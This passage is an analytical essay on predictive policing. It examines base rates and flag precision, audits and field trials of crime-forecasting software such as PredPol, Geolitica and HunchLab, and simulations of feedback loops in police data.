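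The ministry and Statewatch also give different accounts of whose data the project used. The ministry said that it collected police data only on its study group, people with at least one conviction and a completed probation risk assessment. Statewatch found that the data-sharing agreement with Greater Manchester Police covered between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. Someone with a conviction can also appear in police files as a victim, so these categories are consistent with the ministry's statement. The numbers are harder to reconcile, because the data from Greater Manchester and West Midlands Police together covered only 8.4% of the study group's 274,811 members, or about 23,000 people. The agreement may describe the data the ministry hoped to get, since the forces supplied much less than it expected.

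Adding the contested police data to the ministry's model did not improve it, though the sample was too small to rule out a benefit. The agreement had said that police "health markers", which cover things like mental illness, addiction and self-harm, would have "significant predictive power", but the police variables that did predict violence were mainly about past offending. In the ministry's own records, the most precise warning sign for men was violence in custody, particularly against staff.

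### What police can infer from a flag

Serious violence is rare, which limits what we can learn about one person from even a good score. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 will commit serious violence, and a tool flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else.

| | Will commit serious violence | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,900 | 10,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 89,100 | 89,300 |
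| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 10,700 flags are right, a precision of 7.5%. It is easy to hear that the tool wrongly flags 10% of harmless people and conclude that 10% of its flags are wrong. In fact 92.5% are, because harmless people outnumber violent ones by 99 to 1 and a tenth of a very large group is still a large group. The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × share of violent people flagged) ÷ (share of all people flagged)

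The base rate is the share of the population who will be violent, here 1%. If it were 20%, the same tool would flag 24,000 people, of whom 16,000, or 67%, would be violent. So a vendor's figures for a tool's precision in one population are a poor guide to its precision in another. With a base rate of 1%, the tool would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of harmless people to about 0.8% for half of its flags to be right.

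The ministry's research shows the same effect in real data. Over nine years, 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women were convicted of serious violence. Using the same threshold as the probation service's current tool, the best models were correct for roughly 1 in 5 of the men they flagged and 1 in 15 of the women. On data held back for testing, the figure for women was closer to 1 in 22. The model for men was 93.5% accurate on the test data, but a rule that flagged nobody would have been about 95.5% accurate.

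A flagged person in the example is still 7.5 times as likely to commit serious violence as the average person, and over 30 times as likely as someone without a flag. Police can reasonably infer that the flagged group deserves attention before a random group of the same size, but not that any particular member will be violent, because more than nine in ten will not. The flag also isn't evidence that a person has already committed a crime.

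Officers may also count the same facts twice. A man's three arrests for assault may seem to confirm his high score, but if the model used those arrests to calculate the score, they add no further evidence about his risk. A recent threat described in a witness's statement would add evidence, provided the model had not already used it.

A common reply to the base-rate problem is that a weak flag can justify an offer of help even if it cannot justify coercion. If a youth worker offers job training to all 10,700 people, the 9,900 who would never have been violent lose very little, and some may be glad of it. If police stop and search all 10,700, they search about 12 harmless people for each violent one. The argument that preventing a murder is worth a dozen unnecessary searches assumes that the searches would prevent it, which a correct forecast does not guarantee. It also assumes that others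 may decide to accept harm on innocent people's behalf.

The distinction is hard to maintain once a list exists. Chicago used its scores to help choose people for "custom notifications", which were supposed to connect them with social services. But under the department's own rules, anyone who had received one could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. District commanders could also use the scores to help pick targets for tougher prosecution, and from 2015 officers referred to the scores in arrest reports. The list left out gunshot victims whom police had never arrested, although they would have been obvious people to include if help had been the only aim.

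## Do the forecasts come true, and does acting on them reduce crime?

A forecast can be accurate without reducing crime. For example, software might correctly predict thefts in a car park, but the patrol might pass through an hour too early to stop them. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) lists other possible reasons: the forecast may be too vague to act on, the police response may not work, or officers may ignore the forecast. A patrol might also deter crime in a place that the software chose badly. Accuracy and crime reduction therefore need separate evidence, and the evidence on accuracy is better.

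### An audit in Plainfield

*How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) is a rare outside check of a commercial system. Journalists at The Markup, an American news outlet, found Geolitica's forecasts on an unsecured cloud server and compared those for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the city's crime reports from late February to mid-December 2018.

The software had made 80 predictions a day, or 23,760 in all. Each named a type of crime, a box about 500 feet (150 metres) across, and a police shift of nearly 12 hours. The journalists counted a prediction as correct if a crime of that type occurred in the box during the shift. They enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

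| Crime | Predictions | Share that were correct | Reported crimes | Share that were predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 14% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 7% |

No software could have had a success rate much above 0.1% with 10,141 predictions and only 116 burglaries. Even a system that predicted every burglary exactly once would have been right about 1.1% of the time. The last column is a fairer test, and the software did poorly on that too, missing 86% of the robberies and assaults and 93% of the burglaries.

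The Markup concluded that the software was slightly better than throwing darts at a map. This seems about right for burglary but harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so by a rough calculation, randomly placed boxes would have contained nearly 4% of the burglaries and 2% of the robberies and assaults. The software did about twice as well as random placement for burglary and seven times as well for robbery and assault.

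Comparing the predictions with randomly thrown darts is a weak test, though, because officers already have some idea where robberies happen. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, a former customer, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. A map of the previous year's crimes would have been a better comparison, but the audit did not include one. The audit is also weak evidence about the software on sale in 2026, since SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the source code for Geolitica's prediction model.

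### How the yardstick changes the score

Accuracy figures depend heavily on what counts as a correct prediction. When The Markup counted a prediction as correct if any type of crime occurred in the predicted box, accuracy rose to 18%.

The size of the area and the length of the forecast matter just as much. In a German pilot of Precobs, burglary software that issues alerts after certain break-ins, about a quarter of alerts were followed by another burglary within 600 metres and seven days. Geolitica's rate in Plainfield was only 0.1%, but each Precobs alert had nearly 500 times as much space and time to come true as a Plainfield prediction.

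Long forecasts can also mislead the people who use them. Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, used 400-foot cells but forecast a month at a time. They marked the cells where their model gave at least a 40% chance of a property crime. A 50% chance over a month is about 2% a day, or less than 1% in an eight-hour shift.

Researchers often adjust for area with the predictive accuracy index:

index = share of crimes in the flagged area ÷ share of the whole area flagged

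On this index, a score of 1 is no better than chance. Mohler and colleagues report that PredPol's algorithm scored 85 in Maidstone, in Kent, England, and 3.5 in the Southwest division of Los Angeles. The Maidstone score was 24 times higher, but the algorithm caught only about twice the share of crimes there, 9.8% compared with 4.7% in Southwest. The Maidstone police division covers 393 square kilometres, much of it countryside with little to steal, so almost any sensible forecast would score well there. The index is therefore useful only for comparing methods in the same place.

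Mohler and colleagues compared an algorithm's forecasts with a human analyst's in three police divisions. The algorithm and the analyst each chose 20 boxes on the map per shift, and the researchers counted the crimes in boxes that officers had not been told to patrol. They also calculated how well a simple map of the past week's crimes would have predicted crime.

| Share of crimes caught by | Maidstone | Sevenoaks, Kent | Southwest, Los Angeles |
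|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 9.8% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| Crime analyst | 6.8% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Seven-day map | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Random boxes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm clearly predicted crime better than the analysts did. But the analysts, who spent one and a half to four hours a day on the task, did not do statistically better than the seven-day map. A week of crime reports is a poor basis for a forecast, and the algorithm used a year of them.

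The algorithm's boxes in Southwest also moved much less than the analyst's. On average, 97% of them were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. PredPol was sold as tracking daily changes in risk, but much of its advantage may have come from staying with places that always had a lot of crime while the analyst followed the latest reports. If so, a map of the past year's crimes might have done nearly as well. The trial did not test such a map, although Mohler and colleagues cite earlier work on homicide records in which a similar model outperformed long-term maps.

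### When a good patrol makes the forecast look wrong

Forecasts are much harder to check against crime reports once police act on them. Suppose software flags 1,000 boxes on a map, and 20 of them would each have a burglary if police didn't patrol. Officers patrol the boxes and prevent half of the burglaries, so the records show 10, a hit rate of 1%. The records would be the same if the forecast were worse, with only 10 burglaries coming in the flagged boxes, and the patrols deterred nobody.

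Patrols can also make a poor forecast look good. If officers patrol 1,000 randomly chosen boxes and find someone with cannabis in 30 of them, the recorded hit rate is 3%, although the software predicted nothing. Patrols are more likely to lower the recorded hit rate for burglary and to raise it for drug possession.

A vendor can therefore attribute any incorrect forecast to deterrence, while a critic can argue that officers found the crime in a correct one only because they looked harder. One solution is to check only the forecasts that nobody acted on. The Markup could largely do this in Plainfield, where police had bought the software but said they rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. Officers had visited only 129 of the 23,760 predicted boxes during the relevant shift, apparently by coincidence.

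Researchers can also keep some forecasts from officers on purpose, as Mohler and colleagues did. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes on days when officers did not have the forecasts and 3.9% on days when they did. The researchers expected patrols to lower this share, but the counts were 46 crimes and 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A clear drop in crime inside the forecast areas would not show that crime had fallen overall, because offenders might have gone elsewhere. To find out whether it had, researchers have to compare places, days or people that got the forecasts with similar ones that did not.

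### What the field trials found

| Place and period | Who acted on the predictions | Comparison | Effect on crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2011–13 | Three divisions on 249 random days | The same divisions on 261 days with analysts' boxes | 7.4% reduction, but compared with no patrol |
| Shreveport, 2012 | Three random districts | Three districts with hot-spot maps | No detectable difference |
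| Philadelphia, 2015–16 | Fifteen random districts, with three kinds of patrol | Five districts with ordinary policing | No statistically significant change |
| Stuttgart and Karlsruhe, 2015–16 | Two police departments | Earlier years | Unclear |
| Chicago, 2013 | Police with a list of 426 people | Similar people not on the list | No reduction in shootings or homicides |

Kent is missing from the table because police there never sent officers to the predicted boxes. The Kent trial measured accuracy only.

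The main evidence that forecasts reduce crime is a trial in Los Angeles. Officers patrolled areas marked as boxes on a map. An algorithm chose the boxes on some randomly selected days and an analyst chose them on the others, and the officers did not know which had chosen them. They spent an average of 31 minutes a day in each box. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols of the algorithm's boxes reduced burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week, while patrols of the analysts' boxes had no significant effect.

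The researchers calculated the 7.4% by looking at how crime varied with the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes, and using this to estimate how much crime there would have been with no directed patrol. It is not the difference between algorithm days and analyst days. The draw randomized the choice of boxes but not the minutes officers spent in them. Officers went to the boxes when they had time to spare, and they probably had more of it on days with less crime. Some of the apparent effect could therefore be due to quiet days leading to more patrol.

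Police recorded almost the same amount of crime on algorithm days as on analyst days. In the Foothill division, they recorded 346 crimes on the 62 algorithm days and 347 on the 62 analyst days. In Southwest, they recorded 981 on 117 algorithm days and 986 on 117 analyst days. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. Overall, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days. The trial did not demonstrate a benefit, but it could have missed a real one of a few per cent because daily totals ranged from 1 to 18.

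The estimated effects of the algorithm and the analysts are both imprecise, and judging by their published margins of error, chance could easily produce the gap between them. The results therefore don't show that the algorithm was better, even though only its effect was statistically significant.

The claimed effect is also surprisingly large. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes contained only 4.7% of crimes when officers were not sent there, so preventing every one of those crimes would have reduced the total by less than 5%. A 7.4% reduction would require patrols to prevent crime outside the boxes too. Mohler and colleagues think the patrols did, because an offender who sees a police car may avoid committing crimes for hours. This is plausible, and some hot-spot studies have found that benefits spread to nearby streets.

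Five of the seven authors had a commercial interest in the result because they held stock in PredPol, which two of them had founded. The other two authors worked for the police forces in the trial. The paper discloses all this and gives enough detail for others to check the reasoning, but the independent trials have not reproduced the result.

Police in Shreveport compared forecasts with the method they were meant to replace, maps of recent crime clusters. Three districts got maps from a statistical model that the department had built itself, using past property crimes, juvenile arrests and calls about disorder. Three similar districts got the cluster maps. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols. The *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, published in 2014 by the American research organisation RAND, found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the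 districts with forecasts.

With six districts, the trial could have detected only a large effect. Commanders also never held the monthly meetings that were supposed to keep tactics consistent, and the hours spent on the programme fell by more than 60% over its course.

The one encouraging result came from two forecast districts that shared a commander, where property crime fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts in the first four months. This commander had dedicated patrol cars that did not answer routine calls. In the third forecast district, where the cars did answer calls, crime did not change significantly. Officers worked about 2,000 hours per district under the first commander and fewer than 1,200 in the third district. The forecasts may therefore have worked because enough effort went into acting on them, or the extra policing may have reduced crime without their help. The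 drop may also be a coincidence, since researchers who split a trial by commander and by month have a good chance of finding a success somewhere.

The districts that used the forecasts spent 6–10% less on labour and vehicles than the others. If the forecasts caused that saving, it would be a reason to use them even without a larger fall in crime. But RAND had to assume that both groups would otherwise have spent the same.

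*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) mainly examined what officers should do in the places that software flags. HunchLab software chose three grid cells per district for each eight-hour shift. In five districts, officers heard about the cells at roll call. Five more districts also had a marked car dedicated to the cells, and another five had an unmarked car instead. The last five had no forecasts and policed as usual. The trial covered property crime for three months and then violent crime for another three.

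Property crime in and around the flagged cells was 31% lower with marked cars than in the control districts. But the uncertainty ranged from a 73% reduction to a 78% increase, so the difference was not statistically significant. Property crime was slightly higher with the other two approaches. Violent crime was 56% higher in the roll-call districts and 24% higher in those with marked cars, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

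The percentages look large because the counts behind them are small. The control districts had 68 property crimes in the flagged areas over three months. If the marked cars prevented 31% of a similar number, they prevented about 21 crimes in roughly 450 car shifts, or one for every 21 shifts.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the forecasts from the effect of the marked cars, because the control districts had neither. A marked car in an ordinary hot spot might have done just as well. The researchers had no financial interest in HunchLab or the companies that owned it.

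Police in the Stuttgart and Karlsruhe areas of south-west Germany tried Precobs for six months and commissioned the Max Planck Institute for criminal law to evaluate it. The institute had no say in how the police set up the pilot, which had no control group. Location data from police cars showed that police presence rose by about half during a typical alert.

Burglary fell in Stuttgart, but it had also fallen the year before. In Karlsruhe it rose by 58%. In the areas that Precobs covered, even in Karlsruhe, burglaries became less likely to follow one another closely. This would be expected if the program worked, but it could also be ordinary variation between one winter and the next. *Big Data bei der Polizei?* (2017), a press release from Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner (LfDI), reported hardly any positive effect. It would be safer to conclude that the pilot could not show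 whether there was a positive effect.

In a survey of more than 700 police staff, about half thought the approach was promising. Those who had dealt with many alerts were more likely to oppose continuing it, perhaps because they had to neglect other work. The state ran a second pilot in 2017 and 2018 but did not adopt the software.

Saunders and colleagues evaluated the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which was much shorter than the later one. It named 426 people whom a model rated as most at risk of gun violence, based on who had been arrested with whom. They compared these people with others who had similar records but were not on the list, and checked whether the city's homicides departed from their earlier trend.

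People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects after a shooting. The model may also have correctly identified people who would shoot someone, since a comparison based on police records can't account for every difference between people. District commanders had to decide for themselves what to do about the people on the list. John Hollywood, one of the researchers, told ABC7 Chicago that, as a reviewer had put it, nobody should be surprised if just handing out a list achieved little.

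Chicago police defended the list as accurate. In 2016, Chicago magazine reported their claim that it included three out of four of that year's shooting victims and 80% of the people arrested in connection with shootings. The magazine noted that nobody outside the department could verify this. Even if true, the figures mean little without the length of the list, because a department can include most victims by listing enough people. By 2018, the list had scores for nearly 400,000 people.

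### What prediction adds to hot-spot policing

Ordinary hot-spot policing has a much better record. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a 2012 review by the Campbell Collaboration, which compiles research on social policy. The review found that 80% of hot-spot interventions produced noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. Some of these used far more officers than a normal patrol. In an earlier Philadelphia experiment, hot spots that officers patrolled on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week, had 23% fewer crimes than comparison areas. But a trial by Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd, which aimed for only three hours of patrol a day, also found significant effects. Most of the prevented crime does not seem to have moved elsewhere.

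These results support sending officers to places with a lot of crime, however police identify them. They also give predictive policing some indirect support, since the areas it flags are often hot spots too. So patrols guided by forecasts would probably reduce crime compared with no extra patrols, even if the forecasting added nothing. To find out what forecasting adds, a trial must give both groups the same amount of patrol and vary only how the locations are chosen. The Los Angeles and Shreveport trials came closest to this, and neither showed a clear difference in crime between the groups.

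Even at best, predictive software may prevent only slightly more crime than an analyst's forecasts. In Southwest, the algorithm correctly predicted 4.7% of crimes and the analyst 2.1%. If patrols prevented half of the crimes in their boxes and none elsewhere, switching from the analyst to the algorithm would reduce these crimes by 1.3%, which is too little to notice in most police statistics. The switch might still be worthwhile if the software was cheap, particularly as it would save the analyst up to two hours a day.

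### Two readings of the same trials

Defenders of predictive policing can point out that the algorithm was more accurate than human analysts in all three divisions where researchers tested it. They can also argue that a trial too small to detect a benefit does not show that there is none. *Micro Places*, the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's catalogue of policing research, lists the Los Angeles trial as very rigorous and the strategy as effective.

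In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) argue that the marked police cars in Philadelphia worked in practice, but that crime in a few blocks during one shift is too rare for statistics to confirm it. Their graphical analysis also suggests that the cars reduced property crime across whole districts, although in an earlier paper they and their colleagues had thought the effect was probably too small for that.

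Sceptics can reply that the one significant overall reduction in crime comes from a trial whose authors mostly held stock in the product, and disappears when we compare the randomised days. They can add that anyone who takes the 31% fall in property crime in the Philadelphia experiment seriously should also accept the 56% rise in violent crime as serious evidence. Ratcliffe and colleagues advise great caution about the violence figures and know of no theory that would explain the rise. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions rates the experiment "No Effects".

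As defenders say, none of these trials rules out a modest benefit. But police who buy forecasting software usually have hot-spot maps already, so vendors should have to show that the software does better. There is fair evidence that it can forecast crime more accurately, at least compared with maps of the past week, but the sceptics have the stronger case on whether it reduces crime. These trials are also about a decade old. Newer software may forecast better, but it would still face the problem that crime rarely happens in any one block during one shift.

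For a better trial, the National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* recommends that the treatment and control groups use the same tactics and the same amount of effort. It also suggests checking whether forecasts and hot-spot maps send officers to different places, since otherwise there is no difference to test. Taylor and Ratcliffe considered four changes to the Philadelphia design and found that only larger patrol areas, with more crime in them, would give a trial a good chance of detecting an effect. They acknowledge that larger areas would put more residents under police scrutiny. Larger areas would also give up the block-by-block precision that was supposed to distinguish predictive policing from what police were already doing.

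## How do predictions feed back into police data?

Patrols change the crime records that forecasting software learns from. In the field trials, this made forecasts hard to check. It can also make them worse, because if officers find crime wherever the software sends them, their discoveries may lead the software to send them there again.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a Council of Europe study, gives the example of a neighbourhood with average crime that police watch unusually closely. Officers record more crime there than elsewhere, so the software ranks it highly and the department sends more patrols, which then record even more crime.

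This feedback loop occurs only if patrols add more records than they prevent and the software learns from the types of record they add. Much of the debate about feedback loops is over how often both conditions hold.

### An urn with two colours

Danielle Ensign and colleagues, in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each past crime record, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour. If she discovers a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer patrols A next.

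The model's assumptions are favorable to the police, since the officer discovers crime at its true rate in both areas and has no prejudice about whom to stop. The goal is for an area with 55% of the crime to get 55% of the patrols.

Suppose A and B have equal crime, but the urn starts with 60 records for A and 40 for B, perhaps because A once had a more diligent sergeant. The officer discovers a crime on half of her patrols. Out of 1,000 patrols, about 600 go to A and produce 300 records, while 400 go to B and produce 200. The new records split 60 to 40 like the old ones, so on average they don't reduce the error.

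In any single run, the split shifts by chance before it settles. With 100 starting records, area A's share usually ends up between 50% and 70%. With 10, it could end up anywhere from about 30% to 86%. The result depends on the starting records and on chance, but not on how crime is divided between the areas.

Most forecasting software, however, flags the places at the top of a ranking instead of drawing lots. If the officer always patrols the area with more records, she goes to A every day and B never gets another record. After 100 discoveries, A has 160 of the 200 records, or 80%. After 900, it has 96%. The same would happen if B had twice as much crime as A, because no officer would be in B to discover it.

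Suppose the officer goes back to drawing balls, but A really does have slightly more crime. She discovers a crime on 60% of her patrols in A and 50% in B, so A's fair share is 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 55%. If the records start out equal, the first discoveries split 55 to 45, which is correct. But once A gets 55% of the patrols, it produces 59% of the new records. A's higher crime rate counts twice, through how often she goes there and through what she finds on each visit. A's share keeps growing towards 100%. Ensign and colleagues show that any difference has this effect, even one between crime rates of 11% and 10%.

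This result describes the very long run, and the drift can be extremely slow. The table gives rough averages for this example, starting with 50 records for each area. In the last column, the urn loses 1% of its balls after each patrol, the rate Ensign and colleagues use in their simulations to imitate software that discounts old crimes.

| A's share of records | Patrols needed if all records count | Patrols needed if 1% of records drop out each time |
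|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,500 | 280 |
| 70% | 20,000 | 530 |
| 80% | 440,000 | 840 |
| 90% | 50 million | 1,300 |

At one patrol a day, 50 million patrols would take about 137,000 years, and 1,300 would take about three and a half years. Old records slow the drift because each new discovery changes the total less. Software that concentrates on recent crime is therefore more vulnerable to feedback.

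### Discounting expected discoveries

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the second ball is the other colour. If A gets 60% of the patrols, she therefore counts only 40% of her discoveries in A but 60% of those in B. With the same crime rates as before, 1,000 patrols would produce these figures:

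| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes discovered | 360 | 200 |
| Share of discoveries counted | 40% | 60% |
| Records added | 144 | 120 |

A gets 144 of the 264 new records, or 55%, which is its fair share. This works for any split of patrols. If A's share of patrols is x, the expected number of records added per patrol is:

A: x × 0.6 × (1 − x)

B: (1 − x) × 0.5 × x

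Both lines contain the factors x and (1 − x), which cancel when we divide one line by the other, leaving only the ratio of the crime rates, 0.6 to 0.5. New records therefore arrive in the right proportions and gradually outweigh the old error. Pollsters make a similar correction when they give less weight to each answer from a group they have interviewed too often.

A police force could apply the correction without the vendor's help, because it changes only the software's input data. Ensign and colleagues tested it in simulations with PredPol's published algorithm. The uncorrected forecasts fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle on the right shares, while the corrected ones hovered around them, though still with a lot of noise.

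To apply the correction, police must know which crimes officers discovered, which the public reported, and how likely a patrol was to be in each place. They may not have this data. Where patrols go must also be partly random. If the officer always patrols A, the correction discards everything she finds there, and she learns nothing about B. A department that patrols only the top 20 boxes would have to send some officers to lower-ranked places, which may be hard to justify to residents of the top 20.

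The correction also can't fix bias in what officers do when they arrive. If A and B have equal crime but officers search twice as many people on each visit to A, A will still account for two thirds of the crime in the corrected records.

### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known demonstration of the problem is Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol's algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To find out where drug crime happened without relying on police data, they used census data and a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

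According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*, police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than elsewhere. Police had already been concentrating on those areas, and the algorithm recommended that they keep doing so. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find additional crime in the places the algorithm chose, it targeted those places even more heavily.

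Ensign and colleagues compared two areas from the same data: the one with the most records, which had 609, and one picked at random, which had 7. The first area had 87 times as many records, but its estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high. Dividing patrols between the two in proportion to estimated drug use would give the first area 61%. In the urn simulation, using discovered crime alone, the first area ended up with all the patrols.

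People don't always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live is an imperfect map of drug crime. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, which Lum wrote for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors. This is a reasonable defence of the map as an approximation. Users' homes would have to be a very poor guide to where drug crime happens to explain a 200-fold difference.

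A more serious objection is that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. HRDAG explains that Lum and Isaac chose drugs because health surveys offered an independent measure, and argues that any biased records would cause similar problems. The study shows that police records can badly misrepresent where an offence happens, but we cannot assume that burglary records are as distorted as drug records. The Oakland case is also hypothetical, because the city's police "turned down predictive policing", according to the web address of Motherboard's *Minority Retort*.

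### Does victim-reported crime solve the problem?

Vendors have a good reply to the Oakland study. PredPol said that it used no drug offences, traffic citations or arrests, and the company that created HunchLab said that its crime data came from victims. Someone who comes home to a broken window will report it whether or not a patrol car passed that day. If software learns only from such reports, patrols can't create the records that would send them back to the same area.

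The urn model supports this reply. Suppose residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, so A gets its fair share of reports, 54.5%. The formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper then gives A's eventual share of patrols for any mix of discovered and reported crime.

| Weight on discovered crime | A's eventual share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 6% | 54.7% |

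The last row is probably the closest to ordinary police data for crimes with victims. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in which victims or witnesses reported around 80% of the crimes that came to police attention, and officers on the scene reported about 6%. The officers' share must be far higher for drug possession.

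As Ensign and colleagues stress, reported crime cannot remove the feedback entirely, but the remaining error in this example is tiny. It is larger where crime rates differ more. For the two Oakland areas with a fair share of 61%, an equal mix of reported and discovered crime gives about 66%, which is a real error but much smaller than the error from sending every patrol to one area.

However, the calculation assumes that people in both areas are equally likely to report a crime. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tests what happens when reporting rates differ. It uses a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, on whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across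 the city's 19 districts.

The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey and deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They then trained a self-exciting model, similar to PredPol's, on what was left. Each day it picked 50 hot spots, each one kilometre square. With all the crimes, the model gave every district about the right number of hot spots. With only the reported crimes, it made large mistakes:

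| District | Residents victimised in six months | Victims who reported it | Predicted hot spots as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 20% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 126% |

Usaquén had the highest rate of victimisation in the city, and the software would have sent it a fifth of the patrols it needed. Crime also had to be much worse in some districts than in others before the software marked a hot spot. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims went to the police, a cell needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy.

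This test, if anything, favored the software, because the researchers used the same type of model to generate the crimes and to forecast them. A much simpler model, a moving average of past crimes in each cell, made similar errors. This suggests that the errors came from the data and would affect most forecasting methods.

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate. This gave most districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong places, because a district-wide rate cannot show which cells have the most unreported crimes. To fix that, the city would need to survey hundreds of small areas separately.

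It is hard to guess which neighbourhoods under-report crime. People are more likely to report an assault if it involved a weapon or an injury, but poverty has no consistent effect on reporting. Black neighbourhoods do not necessarily report less. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations.

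*Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research that residents' willingness to report crime depends more on whether they see the police as just and legitimate than on whether they think them effective. This could create a different kind of feedback, in which heavy-handed patrols make residents less willing to call the police and the software then treats the drop in reports as a drop in crime. No one seems to have tested this with forecasting software.

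Using victim reports therefore addresses the runaway-loop objection fairly well, but it leaves a different error that more reports will not correct. The Bogotá simulation included no patrols, and its forecasts were still badly wrong.

### Is the model or the data to blame?

The Bogotá and Oakland studies both attribute the problem to the data. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) argue that the algorithm can cause it by itself. They placed simulated crimes at random on a grid of 1,600 cells, so that no cell was more dangerous than any other. The simulated police recorded about 30% of the crimes at first, and a larger share wherever PredPol's algorithm predicted more crime.

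In the first few days, some cells had more crime than others by chance. This was enough to attract patrols, which recorded more crime there and made the difference look permanent. The feedback loop was visible within ten days, and by day 48 the cells had split into a heavily policed group and a lightly policed one.

This shows that a loop can start without any bias in the original records, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is at fault. When Chapman and colleagues switched off police recording, PredPol correctly treated the crimes as random. Semsar and colleagues point out that this experiment changed only the data, so it undermines the claim that the model caused the bias. The loop needs both patrols that create records and an algorithm that responds to clusters, so blaming only one makes little sense.

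The simulation also assumed very high crime rates, with 16,000 crimes a day in one version, or ten in every cell. In the Los Angeles trial, the whole Foothill division recorded fewer than six crimes a day of the types the software forecast. Chapman and colleagues also tried more realistic numbers, based on the London borough of Hackney. The feedback loop was weaker with these numbers, and they describe the results as inconclusive.

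Semsar and colleagues used real crime records from Baltimore to test whether predictive policing was any worse than the method it replaced. They compared PredPol's algorithm with two density maps of past crime, one covering the last month and the other a year or more. They replayed 300 days of crimes, starting in January 2019, and each day distributed 40 or 400 simulated officers across the city, each with a 50% chance of discovering any given crime in their neighbourhood.

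The next day's forecast used the discovered crimes. In half of the scenarios, it also used a random 40% of all crimes to represent calls from residents. Half of the scenarios included every type of crime, and the rest included only aggravated assault. The researchers ran each of the eight scenarios 20 times.

Over 300 days, PredPol's patrols discovered, on average, a larger share of crimes than ordinary hot-spot policing or any other method tested in seven of the eight scenarios. PredPol was also the fairest method in most scenarios, by the researchers' measures of how evenly patrols matched crime.

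But PredPol's bias usually grew faster. Its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the long-term map. By the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate method in six of the eight. This fits the urn model, in which using a longer record of past data slows the drift. Over several years, the long-term map might also have become the fairest method, but the researchers stopped the simulation at 300 days because real changes in crime would have made the results hard to interpret.

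The direction of the bias depended on the type of crime. With aggravated assaults, PredPol increasingly sent police to Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, it shifted towards White ones in most scenarios, and most of the places it over-policed, such as Mount Vernon and Canton, were White. Semsar and colleagues count an area as over-policed when its share of police is larger than its share of crime. Their result contradicts the common assumption that feedback always sends more police to Black neighbourhoods.

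The study treats recorded crime as if it were all the crime in Baltimore, so it can't measure bias already in the records. It also assumes that residents of every neighbourhood report crime at the same rate, which the Bogotá survey gives good reason to doubt, and that patrols never deter anyone. It is better evidence for how the three methods compare than for what would happen in Baltimore.

### Records from unlawful policing

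All these simulations assume that police records describe real crimes, but some records don't. Officers can make unlawful stops, plant evidence, arrest people without cause or persuade victims not to file a complaint. Rashida Richardson and colleagues called the resulting records "dirty data" and looked at American jurisdictions where this data might have reached predictive systems.

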